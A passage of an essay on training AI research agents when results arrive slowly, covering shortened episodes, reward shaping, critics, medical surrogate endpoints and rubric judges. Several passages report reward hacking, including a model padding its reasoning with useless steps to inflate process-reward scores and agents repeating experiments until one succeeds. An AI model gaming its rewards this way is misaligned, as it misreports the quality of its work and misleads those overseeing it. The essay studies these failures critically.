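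The argument also depends on skill from small tasks carrying over to the large decisions that matter in a real laboratory. Greenblatt expects this transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing". He points out that models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 even at work that is hard to grade, such as essay writing. He also says agents can already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, though mediocre research isn't worth much. These are impressions from using the models, which are weaker evidence than a controlled test of transfer.

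Patel doubted that short tasks cover the ideas that matter most. His example was scaling laws, the regular relationships between a language model's size, the amount of data it trains on and how well it predicts text. The idea dates from 2020 and improved the training of GPT-4. An agent can quickly get a score for lowering the error of one small model, but to learn how size and data should grow together, it has to train many models, work out how to compare them, and then wait for a large training run to show whether the answer was useful. Patel saw the same pattern in maths, where AI had by then settled specific conjectures but had not invented anything like group theory.

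Greenblatt replied that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly, and that machine learning depends less on deep, hard-to-reach ideas than maths or physics does. He thinks agents lack practical intuition about which experiments and training methods will work. He also thinks reinforcement learning on step-by-step reasoning could have produced interesting maths results with GPT-3, years before anyone managed it, if researchers had got the details right. Patel suspected the easy ideas would run out by 2030, and Greenblatt conceded that this could be right.

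This reply is about how deep an idea is, but Patel's objection was about how long it takes to show that an idea is valuable, which can be years even for a simple one. A better reply is that a laboratory could turn the discovery of scaling laws into a short task. It could ask an agent to predict, from a set of tiny models, the error of a model ten times larger, and then train the larger model to check the prediction. But somebody would first have to know that the question was worth asking. Short tasks are better suited to teaching agents to answer questions that people have already chosen than to teaching them to choose questions.

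Greenblatt's example also points to a weakness in small experiments. He said plentiful computing lets researchers succeed despite imperfect settings and flawed code. If so, some good ideas will fail in small experiments because of minor mistakes, and an agent trained on these experiments may learn to avoid those ideas.

### Stopping long tasks early

The simplest way to get a score sooner is to stop the agent before it finishes. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion weights to reproduce machine-learning papers, which can take around 12 hours per attempt. They tested it on PaperBench, a set of 20 papers for which the agent has to write working code from scratch. A language model grades the code against a rubric written by the paper's authors.

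The model learned by imitation before any reinforcement learning. An automated pipeline collected papers from three leading conferences and wrote a grading rubric for each, using the paper and its official code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, then attempted the papers without access to that code, and the researchers kept its better attempts as examples for the model to imitate.

These records were too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so Liu and colleagues cut each record into overlapping pieces. Every piece began with the task description and the part where the agent reads the paper, so the goal was always in the context. The overlap repeated some of the steps that came just before. After this training, the agent worked for an average of 733 turns and 8.9 hours per paper, up from 115 turns and 1.5 hours.

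Reinforcement learning followed in three stages, with limits of two, four and six hours per attempt. When time ran out, the environment stopped the agent and a judge graded whatever code existed. The researchers split these attempts into pieces too, and compared each piece's grade with the average grade of all pieces from the same task.

| Stage of training | PaperBench score |
| --- | --- |
| General supervised training | 38.63 |
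| Imitation of long records, in pieces | 55.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.59 |

Imitation accounts for 17.3 of the 24 points gained, and reinforcement learning for 6.7. So the results show that shortened episodes can improve an agent that has already learned to work for hours by copying a stronger model, but they are weak evidence that shortened episodes could teach that ability from the start. No run stayed at two hours for the same amount of training, so it is hard to tell how much of the later gain came from longer limits and how much from more training. The judge used in training was a different model from PaperBench's official judge, so the agent probably didn't gain its points just by learning what one grader rewards.

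The time saved is useful but limited. Faraday's 659 updates, with no overlap between batches, would take 55 days with a two-hour limit on each attempt, 165 days with a six-hour limit, and 330 days if every attempt ran for 12 hours.

Stopping an agent early works well when the task is to reproduce a paper, because half-finished code can earn partial credit. But an experiment stopped two hours into a twelve-hour run may reveal nothing about the hypothesis. A short time limit also encourages the agent to start with whatever earns points fastest, whereas a careful researcher might spend those two hours checking the data.

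### Shrinking the data

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, kept the whole task but shrank its dataset. They started from 60 of the 75 Kaggle contests in MLE-bench, which Yang and colleagues also used. Those 60 averaged about four million examples each, and running a program on one took 196 seconds on average. On their synthetic contests, which had 50 to 200 examples each, a run took 14 seconds. At those speeds, an attempt with 20 runs takes about five minutes instead of 65.

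Taking a small sample of the real data would have broken the fixed test sets and made the human scores on each contest's leaderboard useless for grading. So they had language models invent new contests, in four steps:

1. One model strips a real contest down to its structure, moves it to a new subject and adds a difficulty such as noise.
2. Another writes code that generates the data from a hidden rule, then runs several simple methods on it to set the scores needed for each medal.
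3. A third writes the program that grades entries.
4. A fourth writes the instructions for contestants.

In one case, a contest to identify animal species in photographs became a contest to classify road damage in 147 blurred, computer-generated images. Automatic checks cut 1,200 drafts to 912 contests, of which 848 went into training.

The reward gave partial credit for progress, with up to 0.1 for using the right format, 0.3 for producing a valid file, and the remaining 0.6 in steps for beating the median, bronze, silver and gold scores. When the researchers rewarded only the format and a gold score, the largest model's medal rate on real contests was 13.6%, compared with 27.3% under the full reward.

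They tested the agents on 22 real contests that had not served as seeds. The model with 8 billion weights won medals in five contests, up from three before training. The 14-billion model went from four to five, and the 30-billion model from three to six. These are large relative improvements, but each model won medals in only one to three more contests. When the 30-billion model ran inside a different agent framework, AIDE, it won no more medals than before.

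Agents trained on about a hundred examples at a time still got better at contests with far more data, probably partly because much of the work is the same at any scale. After training, the 30-billion-parameter model produced a valid entry in every real contest, up from 68% before.

Judgement about which method to use is less likely to carry over, because a large neural network may lose to a simple model on 150 examples and beat it easily on four million. Each run of the agent's code was also limited to 90 seconds during training, compared with four hours in the final test, and the trainers excluded attempts that exceeded the limit. The agent therefore could not learn when a long experiment is worth the wait.

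### Correcting for speed

A laboratory can instead leave experiments at their natural length and correct for the advantage that fast ones have in asynchronous training. Yang and colleagues derived the size of that advantage. Over a training period T, an action x that the agent chooses with probability π(x), and that takes time Δt to run, produces about π(x)·T/Δt results. Its total influence on training is therefore roughly

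π(x) · (T / Δt) · A

where A is its average advantage. Multiplying each update by Δt cancels the division.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a one-minute method with an advantage of 1 or a one-hour method with an advantage of 3. The fast method returns 60 results for every one from the slow method, so its influence is 60 against the slow method's 3. Weighting each result by the minutes it took makes the slow method's influence 180 against 60, which matches the 3-to-1 ratio of their advantages.

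The correction only partly worked. With it, the agent in the text-classification contest found gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and was slower but scored better than the simple statistical model. But average running time still fell as training went on. One likely reason is that weighting can't help a program that hits the time limit and returns no result. The correction also puts a lot of weight on a few slow results, which makes training noisier. Yang and colleagues limited this by dividing each duration by the batch's average.

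Failed programs also earned partial credit. A separate copy of the model added print statements to each program to show when it finished a stage, such as loading the data, and each printed message earned a reward of 0.1. If the agent had added the print statements itself, it could have learned to print the messages without doing the work.

With both changes, a model with 3 billion weights beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model working from prompts alone, by an average of 22% across 12 contests. The small model had trained on each contest separately for one to three days, and its score was the best of 128 attempts. This shows that reinforcement learning can make good use of experiments of varying length. But the agent was tested on the same contests it trained on, so we can't tell whether its skill carries over to a new one.

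Tian and Yang take the opposite approach and subtract a penalty for each minute the agent uses. The penalty should equal the best reward per minute the agent could achieve. Nobody knows that rate in advance, so they estimate it from past attempts and keep updating it. Suppose a quick method scores 0.6 in 10 minutes and a slow one scores 0.9 in 30. With no penalty, the agent chooses the slow method, which scores 0.03 per minute. If the penalty is then set to 0.03 per minute, the quick method's score falls to 0.3 and the slow one's falls to 0, so the agent switches. Before the penalty, the quick method scores 0.06 per minute, and it is still the better choice when the penalty rises to that rate.

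With equal training time, a model with 4 billion weights scored on average 19.2% higher with this method than with ordinary reinforcement learning across 20 of 22 contests. It scored 85.7% higher on a task based on nanoGPT, a small language model often used for experiments. The method makes sense when three results that score 0.6 are worth more than one that scores 0.9. In research, the single better result is often worth more, and in those cases penalizing time would steer the agent away from it.

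### Joining short problems into long ones

An agent trained only on short tasks may never learn to keep track of a long one. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tried to teach this skill by chaining school maths problems so that each answer feeds into the next, and rewarding only the final answer. In one example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which makes $10. A wallet costs ten times that, or $100. Betty has half the price and her family gives her another $45, so she still needs $5. The 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, so he writes 1,040 pages a year.

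One run trained a model with 3 billion parameters on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each stage. Other runs used the same amount of compute on only single problems, only chains of five, or a random mix of lengths. The table gives the percentage of new chains each model solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
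| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

These results count against the simplest version of the case for short tasks. Training on single problems improved the model's performance on them but hardly helped with chains. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 39% of chains of five, but it solved only 3.6%. Long chains evidently require something extra, such as keeping track of earlier answers, which the model didn't learn from single problems.

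Training only on the longest chains failed too, and Motwani and colleagues explain why with a simplified mathematical model. When only the final answer earns a reward, the useful signal in a batch is proportional to the number of successful attempts. An agent that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step chain about once in 1,024 attempts, and each further step doubles the number of attempts needed. If the agent has nearly mastered the first nine steps before training on ten-step chains, almost half of its attempts succeed from the start of that training. In their model, learning the earlier steps first makes the number of attempts required grow polynomially with chain length instead of exponentially.

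The mix of chain lengths can vary, which is a more practical result for expensive research. When the researchers replaced some of the long chains in the training data with short ones, accuracy held up as long as the shift was mild, but training took more computing. A laboratory could thus use fewer slow examples if it did more training on fast ones. The gains also extended beyond chains to harder maths. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the model's score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% for ordinary training on single problems.

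Chaining adds steps to a task without delaying the grade. It also specifies the agent's next step, whereas a researcher has to decide which problem to work on next. The mathematical model assumes that each short task is the start of a longer one, and that learning the later steps doesn't damage the earlier skills. A three-month project may not divide neatly into pieces that somebody can grade.

### Rewarding ideas with short experiments

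*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose job is closer to what Greenblatt had in mind. The agent proposes ideas for better AI training, and short experiments measure how good they are. A language model also writes the code for each idea, and an automatic system runs it. In one setting, the idea had to improve nanoGPT, a model with 124 million weights, in 25 minutes of training on eight H100 chips. In another, it had to improve how a model with 1.5 billion weights learns maths through GRPO, again within a fixed time.

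Si and colleagues first used the scores to search for better ideas, without training the agent that proposed them. In each round, the agent saw earlier ideas and their results, then combined the good ones or tried something new. After at most ten rounds, the best maths recipe reached 69.4% accuracy, up from 48.0% for the starting code and slightly ahead of the 68.8% achieved by the best student on a Stanford course. The best nanoGPT recipe reached a target error in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9, although human experts had already cut the time to 2.1 minutes. This recipe combined several changes to the model's design with better settings, which supports Greenblatt's claim that improvements stack.

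They then used reinforcement learning to try to make a model with 30 billion weights better at proposing ideas. Each update compared 128 ideas for nanoGPT, or 256 for the maths task. The average score rose in both settings, but the best idea in each batch didn't improve. Average accuracy on the maths task rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, still below the 48.0% that the starting code achieved with no changes.

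Ideas that failed to run scored zero, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so the model learned to reason less and repeat simple ideas that worked. Two standard changes accounted for 51 of its 128 nanoGPT ideas at the start and 119 by the end. One replaced the method of rescaling the network's internal signals, and the other averaged the weights from different points in training.

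Faster feedback would not have fixed this, because the agent already received its rewards quickly. The nanoGPT experiments in all 68 rounds of training would fit into about 28 hours. The problem was that GRPO raises the average reward, while a research group usually cares more about its best idea. The researchers tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gains early on. The experiment used one fairly small model, and a stronger one might explore more. Still, it shows that training on a short, checkable and realistic task doesn't necessarily produce better discoveries.

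If each experiment had taken three months, the same 68 rounds would have taken 17 years. The 25-minute experiments are practical only because small models train quickly, and Si and colleagues warn that the best ideas from them may not work on larger models or other data.

### What short tasks leave out

Small experiments can't directly show some effects that appear only at scale. Greenblatt said the hardest part of AI research to check is "making calls on large experiments", where a laboratory gets only a few tries. He mentioned GPT-4.5, a large model that people at OpenAI reportedly found disappointing. Patel added that researchers discover this kind of problem by training the model and then testing or using it, which an agent can't do inside a small practice task.

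Greenblatt suggested several ways to reduce the problem. Researchers can study which results from small experiments predict those from large ones. They can also make their largest models somewhat smaller, which he thinks companies already do, so that they can make more attempts. To teach agents to find bugs in large training runs, a trainer could plant a subtle error in the code and reward the agent for finding it, since most such errors show up without much computing. He expects agents to have the most trouble deciding which large experiments to run and which settings to use, though he thinks skill learned on smaller tasks will eventually be enough.

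These suggestions would reduce the number of large experiments an agent needs to learn from, but probably not to zero. Someone still has to run a few to find out which small results to trust, and to check again when the methods change.

All of these methods shorten only the running time, and each relies on a task that somebody can grade as soon as the work stops. They don't solve the separate problem of late feedback, as when a funding proposal takes an hour to write but two years to prove right or wrong.

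Patel made a similar point about running a business or negotiating a trade deal, which can't be reproduced in a container. Greenblatt replied that trainers could test agents on unfamiliar real-world tasks lasting a few days, and treat success as a sign that they would do well over longer periods. He also argued that AI could transform the world through research and development alone. That may be true, but it doesn't help trainers prepare agents for research whose results come late.

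His most useful suggestion for late results, in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, is to learn from the agents' real work. An agent working in a laboratory runs experiments that the company needs anyway, and people often find out afterwards whether it did a good job. The company could then reinforce the choices behind the successes, or turn a finished experiment into a new practice task. This saves the company from running extra experiments just for training, but the results still arrive late, and by then the model may be very different from the one that made those choices. A laboratory that ran 80 large experiments a year would also collect only as many results in that year as Faraday learned from in a single update.

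## The case for rewarding early signs of success

Slow results would delay training much less if trainers could reward an agent for early signs that predict them. For example, a gain in a small test might replace a result that takes two more years. Trainers can add early rewards while still waiting for the real result, and these extra rewards help the agent learn which of its actions mattered. Or they can let the early sign replace the real result, at least until the real one arrives. Only replacement saves calendar time, but it is much harder to justify.

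### Bonuses that leave the best behavior unchanged

A bonus for progress can make an agent worse at its task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates this with a bicycle that has to pass through four places in a row to reach a goal. Each move between places costs 1 point and the final move to the goal earns 100, so the direct route earns 97. To speed up learning, the trainer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward between places now earns 2 points, while a move back still costs 1. The bicycle can therefore earn more by going back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip, than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal without punishing it for driving away, and it drove in circles around its starting point.

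The cure is to charge 3 points for every move back. More generally, the trainer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which measures how promising the situation looks. Each action then earns the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the action and s′ is the situation after it. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1.

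With γ = 1, the bonuses along a path of T actions add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In the bicycle example, the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. The direct route now earns 106, the original 97 plus 9. A round trip earns no net bonus, so it still loses 2 points.

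If all endings have the same potential, usually 0, every path from the same start gets the same total bonus, so the best path stays the best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such bonuses preserve the best policy for any choice of potential. They also proved that with any other kind of bonus, the trainer must know more about the task to be sure that a worse policy won't come out best.

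The condition on endings is easy to break in research. If a project that ends with an impressive draft has a higher final potential than one that ends with an honest negative result, the agent earns a larger total bonus for the impressive draft.

The theorem guarantees that the bonuses won't harm the final policy, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the reward an agent can expect from each situation if it acts as well as possible, which is usually unknown. Designers therefore have to approximate it. In one example, an agent collects four numbered flags in order and then goes to a goal, and the potential rises with each flag. If the whole trip takes about 50 steps, each flag is worth 10 points. This works because the designer knows which flags matter and in what order, but designers seldom know this about the milestones in a research project.

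In a test with a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only slightly. However, their size needed less careful tuning than the size of ordinary bonuses. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit depends on the task's own rewards and on the values the agent initially assigns to its actions.

These bonuses would have no effect in ordinary GRPO because every attempt in a group gets the same total bonus, which cancels out when training subtracts the group's average reward. They can help only if training scores each action separately.

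### Critics

A critic's estimate of the final reward can serve as the potential. Suppose an agent is developing a new training method, and the final reward is 1 if the gain holds up and 0 if it doesn't. The critic's estimate starts at 0.10 and changes after each action.

| Action | Estimate before | Estimate after | Step reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads earlier work | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
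| Fixes a bug in the comparison code | 0.15 | 0.40 | +0.25 |
| Runs a control experiment with an unclear result | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Runs a larger test and finds a gain | 0.35 | 0.80 | +0.45 |
| Submits the method for outside replication, which succeeds | 0.80 | 1 (real result) | +0.20 |

The step rewards sum to 0.90, which is the final reward minus the first estimate. If the replication had failed, the last step reward would have been −0.80 and the sum −0.10. This scheme is equivalent to giving the real reward at the end and adding potential-based bonuses, with a potential of 0 once the project is over. When the replication succeeds, the real reward is 1, so the last action earns 1 + (0 − 0.80) = 0.20.

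If the critic wrongly gave 0.70 instead of 0.40 after the bug fix, the bug fix would earn 0.55 instead of 0.25, and the control experiment would lose 0.35 instead of 0.05. The sum would still be 0.90, because the error adds 0.30 to one action and takes 0.30 from the next. But an agent that learns from each step reward separately would become much less likely to run control experiments.

An error in the latest estimate is more serious because nothing cancels it until the real result arrives. If training has to continue before then, with 0.80 used as the outcome, the first four actions receive a total reward of 0.70. If the true chance of success was 0.50, that total is 0.30 too high. With a two-year wait, the agent could go through hundreds of updates before anyone discovered the mistake.

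A common method called generalized advantage estimation lets trainers choose how far to rely on the critic. Without discounting, the advantage of action t is

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

where δ is a step reward from the table and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the action's own step reward counts, so training can proceed at once but depends entirely on the critic. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the final reward minus the estimate just before the action. That gives 0.90 for reading earlier work and 0.20 for submitting the method. A mistaken estimate then affects only the action that follows it, but training has to wait for the real result.

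*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar idea to redistribute a late reward. After every action in an episode, a network predicts the final reward. Each action then receives a share of the reward according to how much it changed the prediction. If this works perfectly, each action immediately receives credit for everything it will lead to, so judging it requires only its average immediate reward. The method learned much faster than standard ones on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, and it improved scores on Atari games, especially those with late rewards. But the network needs many finished episodes to learn from, and redistributing the reward doesn't make the result arrive any sooner.

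### Why developers dropped critics and step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, gives the main reasons critics and step-by-step rewards fell out of favor for language models. The company trained a first version, R1-Zero, with rewards only for getting the final answer right and using the required format. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so it evidently didn't need a grade for each step.

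DeepSeek chose GRPO over proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a critic alongside the model. The critic is usually about as large as the model, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. It also has to predict the final result from a partial answer, which is hard because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier.

In a comparison on maths problems, PPO with λ set to 0.95, the default in most open-source code, did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ set to 1, it came close to GRPO. At 0.95, a step reward that arrives 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its value, so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates. PPO therefore did better when it relied less on the critic. The comparison used only one fairly small model, and better critics might change the result.

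DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems with them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling is too slow. Finally, the model learns to exploit the scorer, which then needs retraining. Process reward models were still good at choosing the best of several finished answers, and DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

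An earlier experiment shows this exploitation. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for each step's score. The model learned to add short, useless steps, some consisting of a single word or an emoji. In one example, these steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but because the scores were positive, every extra step raised the total reward, as each round trip did for the bicycle. The total reached 146.

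Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.12 gets -0.38. The second uses the difference between the scores of neighboring steps as the reward, which keeps the total bounded however many steps the model writes. Both made training more stable on models with up to 7 billion weights.

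They also tested a model that predicted whether the whole solution was correct. Its predictions added nothing to training, probably because a program could already check the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise attributes DeepSeek's success without step rewards to its tasks having checkable answers, and says that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. Slow research also lacks a quick way to check answers, so a model that predicts success could be useful there even though it was redundant in maths.

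The danger of exploitation remains. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests, which have no single correct answer, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage of training, because longer use risked overoptimization.

### Why some agent training has returned to them

Agents that use tools in long tasks have revived interest in critics. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes an agent with 32 billion weights that searches the web and writes research reports. A rubric judge, a language model that grades against written criteria, gives each finished report one reward. StepFun chose PPO because a single grade can't show whether the agent searched well, chose good evidence or wrote clearly. StepFun also cites earlier work in which a critic recognized harmful patterns such as repetitive loops.

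But StepFun set λ to 1, so training still uses the real grade for every action. Its critic helps judge actions only after the grade arrives. This is safer than using the critic's estimates as an early substitute for the grade, but it doesn't shorten the delay.

Critics also suit slow research because they can provide the expected score for a single attempt, whereas GRPO needs a group of attempts. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question, but few laboratories would run 16 copies of a three-month project. A critic takes extra memory, but this is minor compared with the resources needed for months of experiments.

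Step rewards have also returned, often as checks that a program can run. Li and colleagues describe MT-GRPO, which gives a search agent a small reward when a tool call runs successfully and another when the results contain the correct answer. StepSearch rewards each search for finding new evidence that resembles a reference set and penalizes repetition. Both methods need the answer or the evidence in advance, which is available for practice questions but not for open research questions. Li and colleagues also warn that frequent step rewards can lead agents to exploit them or avoid using tools.

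Some researchers have kept learned step scores but changed how training uses them:

- Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use them to credit the correct early steps of solutions that later go wrong, though they acknowledge that the scores are often noisy.
- *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) criticizes earlier models for scoring each step in isolation, and makes each step's reward depend on the preceding steps and on the final outcome.
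- *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum, so that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Summing the scores made training collapse almost immediately.

*Stop Summation* reports the most encouraging result for slow research. Adding 10% of verifiable rewards to the learned scores further reduced exploitation and produced the best model in its experiments, with an average accuracy of 53.3% on five maths benchmarks. A laboratory might follow a minority of projects to their real outcomes and use early estimates for the rest. However, the maths checks came back immediately. In slow research, the agent could exploit a flaw in the scorer for months before the first real result exposed it.

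In *BranPO*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue against judging unfinished episodes at all, because an agent can recover from early mistakes or waste a good start. To test this, they stopped search agents just before the final answer and sampled 32 continuations from the same point. The share of questions with at least one correct answer was 10% to 25% higher than with a single continuation.

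This is a good reason not to label unfinished work simply right or wrong. It is a weaker objection to critics, because an estimate of 0.5 is accurate if half of the possible continuations succeed. A critic's estimates are less reliable when the agent's skill is changing, since an estimate based on how an earlier version of the agent usually finished may be too low for the current one.

Their own method restarts episodes from late points and trains on pairs of continuations, one that succeeds and one that fails. On four sets of questions that required several searches, it gave exactly the right answer 42.2% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the best method that used process rewards. Restarting near the end shortens only the running time, so researchers would still have to wait for a verdict on each continuation.

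### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

The shaping theorem no longer applies once an early estimate replaces the real result. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. A trial that counts deaths can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumor size.

Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out when a surrogate can stand in for the real outcome. The central condition is

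P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the outcome. A surrogate that merely correlates with the outcome can fail this test, because a treatment may affect the outcome in other ways.

For a research agent, Z is how the agent works. The condition requires that if two agents get equally good early results, their findings are equally likely to hold up, even if one ran careful controls and the other repeated a test until it came out well. This is hard to satisfy, and training makes it harder by favoring whatever raises the early score.

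The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a plausible surrogate measure can fail. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. CAST tested whether the drugs saved lives, enrolling only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the irregular beats. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on the placebo.

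The irregular beats did predict death in patients who didn't take the drugs, so more data on untreated patients would not have revealed the problem. Researchers discovered it by randomly assigning patients to receive the drugs or not and counting deaths. To validate a surrogate, statisticians often combine many finished trials and check whether treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the real outcome. For research agents, this would mean comparing several agents with different working habits and following enough of each agent's projects to the end. A large archive of projects by one agent, or by human scientists, would not be enough.

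### Surrogate indices and partial feedback

Economists face similar delays when they study job training or education. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several early measures into one prediction, because several measures are more likely than one to capture the whole effect. They first use older data to learn how the early measures predict the late outcome. Then they predict the late outcome for everyone in a new experiment and compare the average predictions for people with and without the treatment.

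The method was tested on a job-training program in California whose long-term results were already known. Employment over the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year data itself. The method requires that the Prentice condition hold for the combined prediction, and that the link between early and late outcomes be the same in the old data and the new experiment.

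Training could break the link between early signs and eventual success. Suppose 30% of a laboratory's past projects had a positive early test. Of these, 60% held up, compared with 10% of the rest, so 25% of all projects held up. A new version of the agent then gets positive tests in 60% of its projects. At the old rates, 40% of its projects would hold up. But if the additional positive tests come from repeating experiments until one succeeds, those projects may hold up only 10% of the time, and the true rate would still be 25%. Recording the number of repeats would reveal this, but someone would have to think of recording it in advance.

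*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) uses both early signals and final results. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Here the options were podcasts, and the payoff was how much people engaged with a show over two months. The method learns from past shows how early engagement relates to the two-month total. For each new show, it estimates a range of plausible totals and narrows that range as listening data arrive. This worked substantially better than waiting for the full result or optimizing a short-term measure.

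A laboratory could choose among research directions in much the same way, starting a few projects in each and shifting resources as partial results come in. It would account for uncertainty by responding to one promising early test with further tests rather than full confidence. But podcasts are an easier learning problem for two reasons. First, a single show can have thousands of listeners, and averaging their early behavior removes much of the noise, while a research direction may have only a few projects. Second, a podcast's first episodes don't change in response to the algorithm's score, whereas reinforcement learning changes the agent to raise its score.

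### The need for finished projects

All these methods depend on many past cases with known outcomes, and slow research produces few such cases. Suppose a laboratory wants to check whether projects that a critic rates at 0.40 succeed 40% of the time. To estimate their success rate to within ten percentage points (two standard errors), it needs about 96 finished projects with that rating. Checking ratings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to the same precision takes about 340 projects. A laboratory that runs 80 large experiments a year would need more than four years, plus the wait for the last results.

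Published research covers many more finished projects, and a critic built from a language model was already trained on much of it. But failed projects often go unpublished, and papers seldom describe the work at the halfway stage, when the critic has to judge it. Almost all of the published work was also done by people, whose early results may relate to later success differently from an agent's.

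A laboratory could get more cases by having the critic predict an intermediate result instead of the final one. The critic could forecast whether a training method's gain will survive next month on a model ten times larger, instead of whether the method will matter in two years. Real results would then arrive often enough to correct the critic, and the laboratory would need to follow only some projects for the full two years. It should choose those projects at random, including some that the critic rated poorly. If it follows only the projects the critic rated highly, it will never find out which good ideas the agent learned to abandon because the critic underrated them.

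## Rubric judges and human ratings of research

Trainers can grade how well the agent worked instead of having a critic predict how the project will turn out. The grader checks whether the agent tested what it meant to test, made fair comparisons and reported the results honestly. The check can happen as soon as the agent stops, which removes the waiting time but not the running time. Grading the work can also reduce the role of luck, because an agent that runs a sound experiment on a false hypothesis can still earn a good grade. However, the grader has to recognise good work without knowing where it will lead.

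Faraday, the paper-replicating agent, is the most detailed example. Its reward came entirely from a language model that graded its conduct and its results.

### One hidden figure per task

Falck and colleagues built a set of 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent must reproduce one figure the researchers removed from a paper. The agent gets the rest of the paper, the figure's caption, internet access and, in the final version, one hour. It must produce a plot, the code behind it and a write-up. Many of the original experiments used far more computing power than the agent has, so it often has to decide how to shrink an experiment without losing its point.

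Making a task is mostly automatic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finds the plots in a paper and marks their edges, and a program deletes them from the file. The researchers then check every task by hand. They trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and held out 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry and weather forecasting. They estimate that three leading machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 such tasks a year.

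Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model, plans experiments and interprets results, and it delegates the programming to Codex, which runs on a much larger OpenAI model. Training therefore mainly shapes research decisions, such as what to test and when to distrust a result. When Falck and colleagues trained the same model without Codex, it did worse, and training collapsed after about 300 updates.

### How the judge grades an attempt

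Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, writes a separate rubric for each task. It works without the missing figure, so that the rubric covers the paper's claim and not details such as axis ranges. The agent never sees the rubric, which makes it harder to write to the test. Each rubric covers five things:

- how closely the plot resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
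- whether the experiment implements what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and hardware
- whether the agent followed its instructions and avoided cheating

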